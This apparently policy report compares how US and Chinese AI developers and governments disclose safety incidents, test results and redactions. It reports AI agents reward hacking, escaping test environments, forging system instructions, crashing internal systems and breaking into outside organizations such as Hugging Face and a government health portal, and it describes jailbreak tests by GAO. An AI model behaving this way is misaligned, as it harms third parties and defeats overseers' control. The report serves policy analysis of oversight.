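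### Government review and voluntary testing

Chinese developers have to tell their government more than they tell the public. The Standard reports that their models must pass a safety and content review before release, though the rules don't cover changes made to a model afterwards. Someone who downloads a Chinese model can learn that it passed, but not how close it came to failing, because the detailed results aren't public. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of conversations around a Shanghai AI conference, says that Chinese regulators still care mostly about content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

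The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also runs safety tests that companies can register for. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the program has mostly reported results without naming the models, so readers cannot tell which Chinese models have the weaknesses it finds.

American developers choose whether to submit their models to CAISI, which publishes some of its work. Its most detailed public reports on safeguards are about Chinese models and include American models mainly for comparison. State laws require some disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. But no comprehensive federal law guarantees that the public will hear about an incident.

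Neither country's review system would necessarily have caught the attack on Hugging Face. It started during one of OpenAI's internal tests, before the voluntary American review of new models would have applied, as Chatham House pointed out. A Chinese review before release would also come too late to catch an accident in a developer's own research network.

Interconnects, an outside observer, estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, Z.ai has much less time to find problems and write them up. Some of the American companies' caution is also invisible, because the public may not know that a model exists while they test it internally.

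### What happened to the Chinese companies' promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a commitment that included being open about what their models can and can't do. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares it with the commitments that developers, most of them Western, had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The Seoul signatories had made a similar promise of openness, and both groups also agreed to look for severe dangers by attacking their own models and to create teams responsible for safety. The Chinese commitment says more about data security and open models. The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain what they would do if a model crossed one. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit.

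An industry alliance guided by the ministry organized the Chinese commitment, and CAICT announced it. Singer argued that this backing gave the promises extra weight, since earlier pledges from the same alliance had led to regulation. The companies' public record so far doesn't support this. Companies renewed the commitment in a slightly expanded form at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, but DeepSeek was not among them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that year that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy". Z.ai had still not published a framework in June 2026, two years after it promised to set thresholds.

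Shanghai AI Lab has published a plan for reducing frontier risks and results from its own tests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed a separate pledge on the safety of AI agents. Asia Society says that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority. This would explain why they sign a pledge that a ministry supports and then publish nothing that the ministry doesn't require. The American companies' retreat from their promises to pause suggests that companies may also abandon voluntary pledges when competitors are close behind.

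### Break-ins by American agents

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. Even an honest developer may not know what its agents have done. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, a newsletter by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cites the case as a reason to have more than one route to disclosure.

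| What happened | When | When the developer knew | When others learned of it | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models broke into three organizations | During tests that went back to April | By 30 July | By 30 July | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent got into the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | The Australian government on 10 September | The Australian government, in September |

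OpenAI published its full report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. According to Fortune, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. This disclosure was better than most companies' because readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents itself. Anadolu Agency reported that they involved misconfigured tests, the named models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal model. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest tests and two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, when a company that stayed silent ran a clear risk that a victim would speak first. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but it would have been stronger evidence of candor if it had come in May.

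The reporting delay was longer in the Medicare case than in the Hugging Face attack. The agent gained access on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report 84 days later, on 10 September. The Indian Express describes the target as a government health portal, and a government would particularly want to know quickly when an agent gains access to one.

Those 84 days include both the time before anyone noticed and the time OpenAI then took to tell Australia. If OpenAI found out on 8 September, its monitoring failed but it reported promptly. If it found out in June, it waited most of the summer to tell a foreign government. The dates of access and notification don't show which happened, so an incident report should also include the date the developer first knew. The case also shows why a count of public incidents can mislead. Someone who had read everything OpenAI published about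 Hugging Face on 26 August would not have learned of an intrusion that was already more than two months old.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face, which is based in New York, said it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack after the guardrails of American frontier models kept them from helping, according to Axios. News reports differ on how much GLM-5.2 did. A Reuters report carried by The Standard says Hugging Face used it to "contain" the attack, while Axios says "investigate", which could mean only working out afterwards what the intruders had done.

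Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 is good evidence that strict safeguards on closed models can hurt defenders in an emergency, and that a capable model they can download gives them an alternative. American developers could deal with much of this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance. The episode doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is safer than Claude or GPT, since it would have been just as willing to help someone who wanted the same information in order to break in. An American open-weight model with similar skills and permissive safeguards might have worked too. The episode also doesn't show how openly Z.ai would report an accident of its own.

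### What Chinese labs have admitted

Colville searched Chinese labs' 2026 technical papers for signs of similar problems. His employer receives funding from Australia's defense department and is often critical of Beijing, but he gives the labs credit for what they admit. Every lab in his survey was struggling with reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score instead of doing the task. OpenAI said reward hacking was one of the main reasons its agents attacked Hugging Face.

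DeepSeek has been the most open. It reported that a model reached GitHub, a website for sharing code, after DeepSeek had blocked other routes to it. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. Z.ai and the electronics company Xiaomi reported agents that used their network access to look for answers outside the test. Moonshot said that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed Moonshot's systems during training, but did not mention that the model tended to leave its test environment to look for answers. When the American startup Frontier Security ran Kimi K3 in a misconfigured environment in August, the model went straight to GitHub. MiniMax has written about reward hacking in mathematics and chatbots, but not about whether its agents try to escape.

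In September, Alibaba researchers compared their Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. They found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave its test environment, though Qwen3.8 tried too. Another group should repeat the test because Alibaba competes with Z.ai, but Alibaba's disclosure of its own model's attempts is some evidence that it wasn't only trying to embarrass a rival. The researchers did not measure whether any attempts succeeded.

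None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or damaged another organization's systems, and Colville found no evidence of either from outside testers. This absence has four plausible explanations, and more than one may be true.

Chinese labs may have had fewer incidents to disclose. American labs have had somewhat better models and more computing power, so they may have run more agents capable of serious break-ins. That wouldn't be a reason to think Chinese agents are better behaved. In July, UK AISI found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to achieve a goal, according to Chatham House.

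**Chinese labs may do less testing.** The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins all began in hacking tests. A lab that runs few such tests gives its agents fewer chances to escape from one and learns less about what its models might do for customers. Several people told Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. Export controls were also a main grievance in those conversations, so their claim warrants some skepticism, but industry observers also told Reuters that the labs were short of computing power for safety work. The labs' quick releases and lack of published results fit this explanation well.

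Chinese labs may detect fewer incidents. OpenAI didn't realize what its agents had done until four days after a victim announced the intrusion, and a smaller Chinese lab could easily miss a less noticeable one. Open weights make detection harder because Moonshot can't monitor Kimi K3 on other people's machines. If a customer's copy broke into a hospital's systems, Moonshot might never find out, and the hospital might not know which model was responsible.

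Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Officials can also limit the channels labs use for disclosure. Z.ai had kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said included only flaws that were already public. It later took the list down and said future findings would go through state databases. Developers' technical papers still contain plenty of embarrassing detail, so there can't be a complete ban on admitting failure. In September, Zeng Yi criticized secrecy in a newspaper for Communist Party officials, warning that if countries "cover up problems with information silos", an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be only a matter of time.

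The lack of public reports of break-ins by Chinese agents may prove little, depending on how likely a break-in is to become public. Suppose that Chinese agents broke into three outside systems in 2026 and that each break-in independently had a one in five chance of becoming public. The chance that the public would hear of none of them is 0.8³, or about 51%. If each had a nine in ten chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing nothing would be only 0.1%. Nobody knows the true figures, but the chance of disclosure probably depends heavily on who the victim is. An American company that traced an attack to a DeepSeek agent would have strong reasons to announce it, and American officials would gladly repeat the news. The lack of any such announcement is therefore fairly good evidence against a large, detected break-in at an American company, but much weaker evidence against break-ins inside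 China, where victims would report to the same authorities as the lab.

Of the four explanations, less testing has the most direct support, though much of it comes from people in or close to the industry. Companies that test less are also likely to be worse at detecting incidents. A lab or the government in China could have kept quiet about a serious incident, but there is no public evidence of a particular case. Chinese labs could make their record easier to judge by publishing how many hours of agent tests they ran, how many escape attempts they detected and how many succeeded. A report of no escapes in 10,000 hours of monitored testing would be far more reassuring than no report. American labs should publish the same figures, because without them nobody can tell whether three break-ins came from a thousand tests or a million.

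## How does national-security framing change what is disclosed?

National-security framing tends to send information to governments instead of the public, and it makes officials more willing to publish a rival's failures than their own industry's. It also leads to the disclosure of some facts that companies would otherwise have kept private.

### Whose models officials write about

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its best-known public reports cover only a few models, all from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

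President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as NIST noted when CAISI's first DeepSeek report came out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced that report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

The reports don't always name the American models they use for comparison. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI gave scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But in the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI compared Moonshot's model with an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

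CAISI's post about the public agent-hijacking contest is a clearer case of selective emphasis. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worst, but CAISI named no American model in its summary. It singled out only DeepSeek, for failures in a separate evaluation. The underlying paper named every model, so secrecy can't explain the omission. CAISI may have left out the American models' names because several American labs were partners in the research.

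Unequal access to models is also a reason for the imbalance, but the change in what CAISI publishes came with a change of government and mission, not with any new difficulty in testing American models. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission, but CAISI depends on American developers to hand over unreleased models, often with their safeguards reduced or removed. A company that expected a damaging public report might stop cooperating. The center faced the same risk in November and December 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, but it and its British counterpart still issued joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

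More recently the center has published little about anyone. It has released no regular assessments since August 2026, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregated news report that uses the center's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director lasted a few days and the next a few months, and former officials said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center has no permanent head, so it may have stopped publishing for reasons unrelated to security. Some work still comes out through partners. In October the data company Scale AI released a chemistry test developed with the center and ran it on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

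### Methods and results

There is a strong case for keeping some kinds of information secret. A synthesis route for a nerve agent, or working code that exploits an unfixed software flaw, saves an attacker the hardest work. Testers who look for such information will sometimes find it, and publishing it would be reckless. But they can usually publish a result, such as "this model gave workable instructions", without publishing the method that produced it.

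In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published findings from its tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok but withheld the prompts, the recipes and the name of the platform behind each result. Its staff had tested the platforms that spring without telling the developers, randomly assigning two to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four put up some resistance, including refusals and account suspensions, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that outside experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate.

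Withholding the prompts and recipes is easy to justify, but the case for withholding the platforms' names is weaker, since GAO had already said that every platform failed. However, GAO ran only one test on each platform and agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare them, so names might have misled readers more than they helped attackers. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, and MeriTalk reports that OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from. This matters because a plan that an expert assembled with some help from a chatbot is less alarming than one a novice could get from the chatbot alone.

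Different kinds of information call for different amounts of secrecy:

| Information | How publishing it could do harm | What testers could publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon recipe or working exploit | Attackers could use it directly | That experts found it workable, and how long it took to get |
| A jailbreak prompt | It works until the developer blocks it | The success rate now, the prompt after the fix |
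| Test questions | Developers could train on them, which makes later scores meaningless | Scores, and a few examples |
| The threshold for calling a model dangerous | A developer could aim just below it | Who decides, how quickly, and how to appeal |

Some of these secrets should be kept only temporarily. Once a company has fixed a software flaw and its customers have installed the fix, publishing the details does little harm and helps other programmers avoid the mistake. A pathogen recipe has no equivalent fix, so it may have to stay secret indefinitely. Keeping test questions secret protects the test rather than the public. For this reason, Scale kept the models from seeing the questions in its chemistry test, but it still reported that the best models answered about 67% of them accurately.

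### Redaction clauses

Recent laws allow for this distinction but leave much of it to the developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports, but lets them redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts must describe the character of the redaction and its justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

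New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows the Californian law, including on redactions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out anything that would undermine their safety measures or expose sensitive commercial information.

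All three texts apply the same procedure to commercial secrets and dangerous secrets. A reader who finds a redacted passage in a Californian framework depends on the developer's explanation to learn whether it hides a weakness that hackers could exploit or a technique that competitors could copy. The duty to explain is therefore the most valuable part of the Californian clause, but it leaves a gap, because a developer can argue that even describing the redaction would endanger security. The five-year rule offers some protection, because a company that redacts something merely embarrassing has to keep the evidence, which the state's attorney general might later request.

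Under the same laws, some information goes only to officials. Californian developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law, though starting in 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. If OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face happened again, California would probably learn about it within 15 days, but the public might not learn about it until the annual summary unless the victim or the company disclosed it.

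### The classified testing framework

The federal government went further in an executive order of 2 June 2026. It directed national security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers can volunteer a model for this process and give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order also includes protections for their confidential information and intellectual property.

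Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned that even developers might learn little about how the government evaluates their models. The order sets no deadline for a response and defines no standard, so a company would find it hard to challenge a designation.

The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and that month the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described the pages as revealing the framework "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that at the end of October the White House's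 Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement reached in September.

This secrecy is harder to defend than GAO's. Publishing the exact tests, and perhaps the thresholds, could help a developer game the process or reveal to a foreign government what Washington can detect. But it's hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which official makes the decision, how long it takes or whether a company can appeal. The public would need those details to judge whether the government treats companies equally.

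Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the order cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to take a model off the market.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter forbidding access to either model by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models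 off for everyone.

This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Customers had already had access to Fable for three days, although some accounts say the controls halted its launch.

Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons for restricting Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, the company it was restricting. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the directive, said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Eighteen days later, when the government lifted the controls,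 Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that researchers at Amazon had found the technique and that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

That detail was missing from the first statement, and it makes the government's concern easier to understand. Anthropic also reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, foreigners who lost access to Fable could still get the same capability from a Chinese model. But outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the Amazon report. Withholding the prompts is reasonable, since they got past a safeguard. The government could still have published a short statement of what the model did and why that was worse than what other models could do.

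Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This may well be true, but the public learned of the government's finding from Anthropic, which had no reason to pass on an unfavorable one.

The order also affected who could check Anthropic's claims. UK AISI had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, and its staff are mostly foreign nationals. Read literally, the order shut out those staff, along with independent researchers in Europe and Asia. An unnamed security researcher told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that he uses frontier models to track how abilities such as finding software flaws are developing, and that restricting those models could leave defenders less able to anticipate threats.

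Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners approved by the administration. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested this. Anthropic promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and to show them its reports on misuse before publication. Advance notice can help the government warn victims, but it also lets officials request changes that readers would never know about. There is no public evidence that they have done so, and Anthropic did not promise them a veto.

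### Secrecy and software flaws in China

Chinese law makes more of this compulsory. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy. The revision added a category called "work secrets". These are pieces of information that state bodies produce in their work and that aren't state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. The definition is broad enough that a regulator could treat the detailed results of a model's safety review as its own work secret. It is not known whether any regulator has done so, but the vagueness alone may make companies cautious.

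Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own software to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. People who find flaws in other companies' products are encouraged to report them to the state but aren't under the same deadline. They generally may not publish a flaw before a fix is available, and may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

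In December 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a severe software flaw. An Alibaba cloud engineer had discovered the flaw the previous month in Log4j, free software that companies around the world had built into their systems. He reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j and could fix the flaw, which was responsible behavior by the security profession's usual standards.

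Delaying publication until there is a fix is normal practice everywhere. The worry is that Chinese intelligence could use a flaw in the meantime, while only the ministry and the maker know about it. American agencies can also keep flaws they find for their own hacking, and they have a formal procedure for deciding whether to do so or tell the company. The main difference is that American law doesn't generally require private researchers to report their discoveries to the state, though the June executive order set up a clearinghouse for flaws and Anthropic has promised to take part.

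Such rules matter more when AI models can find flaws in large numbers. Z.ai took down its list of flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which left foreign companies with one less way to see what the model could do. Because the flaws were already public, removing the list kept very little from attackers.

### Hiding among the silent

Economists showed in the 1980s that legitimate secrecy makes silence harder to interpret. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed markets in which sellers can prove the quality of their products and buyers know this. The best seller discloses its quality. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers are worse, so the best of those discloses too, and so on until only the worst has nothing to gain. Similarly, if every AI developer could publish its safety results, readers could treat silence as bad news.

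Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this doesn't hold if some sellers can't disclose and buyers can't tell which. A seller with bad news can then stay silent and be mistaken for one that can't disclose.

Suppose that the safety of developers' models is spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and that a share *p* of developers truly cannot publish, whatever their results. The others stay silent if their safety is below some level *t*. The value of *t* takes three lines to work out:

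1. The silent consist of a share *p* with an average safety of 1/2 and a share (1 − *p*)*t* with an average of *t*/2, so their overall average is [*p*/2 + (1 − *p*)*t*²/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*].
2. A developer exactly at *t* does equally well by speaking or staying silent, so *t* equals that average, which gives (1 − *p*)*t*² + 2*pt* − *p* = 0.
3. The positive solution is *t* = (√*p* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) = √*p*/(1 + √*p*).

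The total share of silent developers, *p* + (1 − *p*)*t*, simplifies to √*p*.

| Developers who truly can't publish | Others stay silent below | Silent developers in total | Share of the silent who are hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | – |
| 4% | 1/6 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |

A little legitimate secrecy therefore makes it possible for many more developers to hide bad results. When 4% of developers have a legitimate reason for silence, 20% are silent, and four out of five of those are hiding bad results. Readers also underestimate the safety of developers with legitimate reasons, on average. When 25% of developers have such reasons, readers assume that a silent developer's safety is 1/3, although those who can't publish average 1/2 and those who are hiding bad results average 1/6.

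Among other simplifications, the model assumes that developers know how safe their systems are, can't lie about it and lose nothing else by publishing. It also assumes that readers know how common legitimate secrecy is and care enough to penalize silence, yet Chinese labs have won customers all over the world while publishing few safety results. It treats the share *p* as fixed, but a company can sometimes choose to test inside a classified program. Secrecy is also probably most common for the most dangerous systems. If so, the systems of developers who can't publish would be less safe on average than the model assumes, readers would think worse of silence, and fewer developers who are free to publish could conceal poor results by staying silent.

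Even so, under the model, a trusted outsider could help by reviewing the unredacted results and certifying when a developer's silence was justified. Readers could then distinguish certified developers from the rest and again treat silence from the others as a bad sign. California's requirement that developers justify redactions is a step towards this, though developers write the justifications themselves. A classified federal framework makes it harder, because readers don't know which models the government has tested, what it found or what a company is free to repeat.

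### When security concerns force disclosure

A company can also disclose more because it or officials treat a problem as a threat to the state. Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, on hackers who used Claude, is an example. A company that described the same safeguard failure as ordinary fraud would have had less reason to announce it and would have gained less by doing so. The American agencies' September advisory on distillation also gave far more detail than the public usually gets about a commercial dispute.

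Government testing has filled some gaps that developers left. Z.ai had reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI tested all three and published the results, some of which favored Z.ai. CAISI also checked DeepSeek's claims about V4 Pro. DeepSeek's figures showed the model matching American ones released about two months earlier, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, which included unpublished ones that a developer couldn't have trained on. The published results inform anyone who uses these models, in China or elsewhere, even though CAISI did the work to help the United States compete.

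The Fable suspension also forced some openness. The government wanted assurances about jailbreaks before it lifted the controls. In a post at the end of June, Anthropic explained how its filters work and how far they err on the side of blocking harmless requests. It also proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work for, and how easy they are to use and to find. A common scale would let companies disclose how serious a jailbreak is without publishing the jailbreak itself.

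Mandatory reporting is the strongest of these pressures, but the reports usually go to officials first. A Chinese company that reports an incident to the authorities and a Californian company that reports one to the state's emergency services office both disclose more than they would by choice. The public benefits only if officials act on the reports or pass them on.

### Which effect is stronger?

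The cases show both effects, but for different audiences. Governments have clearly learned more. The public has learned more about the rival country's models, but it isn't clear that it has learned more about those made in its own country.

| Case | What the public gained | What it didn't get | Does security explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's reports on Chinese models | Detailed, independent results | Equivalent reports on American models | Mostly not |
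| GAO's covert tests | Proof that testers got past four American companies' safeguards | Prompts, recipes, names | Yes for the prompts and recipes |
| The federal testing framework | 132 pages, after a lawsuit | Key documents | Partly |
| The Fable suspension | Anthropic's account and its new safeguards | The government's reasons | Only for the technique itself |
| Chinese rules on software flaws | Little | Early or independent warnings | Until there is a fix |

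CAISI published how often GLM-5.2 complied with hacking and biology requests without printing the requests, and it included American models' results on the same tests. Since it can do that safely for a Chinese model, security can't be the reason for not writing a similar report about Claude or GPT once they are on sale. Reports on unreleased models might expose trade secrets or abilities that nobody else knows about, so this argument doesn't apply to all of the more than 40 evaluations.

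The British experience also suggests that a security mission doesn't have to prevent disclosure. UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025 but still published tests in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Britain also depends on American developers for access to these models, but the companies aren't British and the institute has no instructions to promote them. Unflattering results about American models are kept out of American government reports probably less because the subject is secret than because the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, is also responsible for helping those companies win.

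## Does naming a rival state as the threat help or hinder safety rules and cooperation?

Naming China as the threat has helped Washington restrict China, and it has given opponents of binding rules for American developers one of their most effective arguments. The two governments still agreed in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents, though nothing they have announced would slow AI development in either country.

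### When rules look like surrender

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to get ahead of its rival, then write the rules later from a position of strength. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that once officials equate AI leadership with national security, they treat a policy question with several reasonable answers as a matter of survival with only one. A senator who might have weighed the benefits and drawbacks of a testing rule then has to explain why the rule wouldn't help China.

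American politicians have used competition with China as an argument against AI regulation. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose the race without it. OpenAI told the White House that state rules could undermine national security.

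According to Abiri, the belief assumes that the lead will last, that rules slow developers down substantially, and that the extra speed adds more to security than the missing safeguards take away. He rejects all three assumptions. He disputes the first by citing figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. It makes little sense, he says, to give up safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. But the same figures may make someone who thinks that coming second would be a disaster fear rules even more, because even a short delay could lose a small lead.

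Abiri's answer to the second assumption works better for some safety rules than others. A company can publish a safety framework quickly, but having to wait for approval can delay it by months. Abiri relies partly on the example of environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. But a carmaker that waits a year for approval doesn't usually fear that the delay will help a foreign army.

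Abiri finds a similar pattern in China. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required a license for every service offered to the public. The final version dropped this but kept security assessments and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". He admits that his evidence on Beijing's reasons is circumstantial, because China holds no open hearings. If the race did motivate the change, Beijing was apparently willing to slow its companies down for political control but not for blanket licensing.

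### The race argument in Washington

Senators were hearing about China well before DeepSeek's R1 appeared. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, grouping short passages by theme. Leach found three ideas that technology executives promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' AI promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism". At one hearing, Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's approach to regulation. At another, Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values.

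The study is good evidence that executives and senators shared this language, but weak evidence that it changed any senator's mind about a rule. Leach quotes representative passages but does not count how often each idea came up or compare the testimony with later bills. Gupta also told the senators that "something needs to be done". In September 2023, the subcommittee's two leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a plan that included both licenses for advanced AI models and export controls against China. They evidently saw no conflict between licensing and export controls, although Congress never passed the licensing plan.

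White House adviser David Sacks cited a Chinese model to argue against a proposed rule. In June 2026 Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The next day, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, Sacks pointed to the model's first place in a coding comparison and wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and a push for agencies to approve models in advance, which he called "how you lose the AI race."

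Kimi K3 was evidence that China was close behind, but it did not show that approval rules were the reason, because the United States had no general requirement for advance approval. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 18 days in June, which probably cost the company some business, but the withdrawal can hardly explain how Moonshot built a strong model. Five days after Sacks's post, the White House offered a different explanation, accusing Moonshot of copying Fable 5. If that is true, delaying Fable's release would also have delayed Moonshot's access to it.

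Sacks is right that an American approval rule would not bind Moonshot. But he was less alarmed when others wanted to use Kimi K3 to justify restricting Chinese open models. He wrote in a post that Reuters quoted that month that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop". He thought America would keep winning as long as it avoided unnecessary rules. His two positions are consistent if he simply prefers less regulation, but then the Chinese threat isn't the reason for them.

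President Trump treats the race with China more as a limit on regulation than as a reason to have none. In September he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*). In November he told CBS that he didn't mind safety rules and might work with Democrats on them, as long as they didn't put America far behind China (Refresher, *Trump mění postoj k umělé inteligenci*). He did not say how much delay he would accept. Someone who accepts his condition could still support many rules, since a two-week safety check would use up at most about 7% of a seven-month lead.

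### What the same argument has achieved

People who want stronger safeguards have a practical reason to talk about China, because officials who dismiss "safety" will often listen to arguments about security. Vice President Vance said in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". Yet the administration kept the government's AI Safety Institute, renamed it CAISI and told it to focus on national security. In 2026 Trump also ordered a classified testing process and a clearinghouse for software flaws. Security language plausibly saved the institute but did not create it, since the Biden administration had set it up in 2023 with "safety" in its name.

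Chip controls have had the most lasting support. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that semiconductor restrictions began under Trump in 2020 and that Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | How people have used the China argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Chinese labs and American chip sellers | In favor | Expanded under both parties |
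| Voluntary government testing | American developers, lightly | In favor | In use |
| Federal power to block unsafe models | American frontier developers | Against | Proposed by Anthropic, not enacted |
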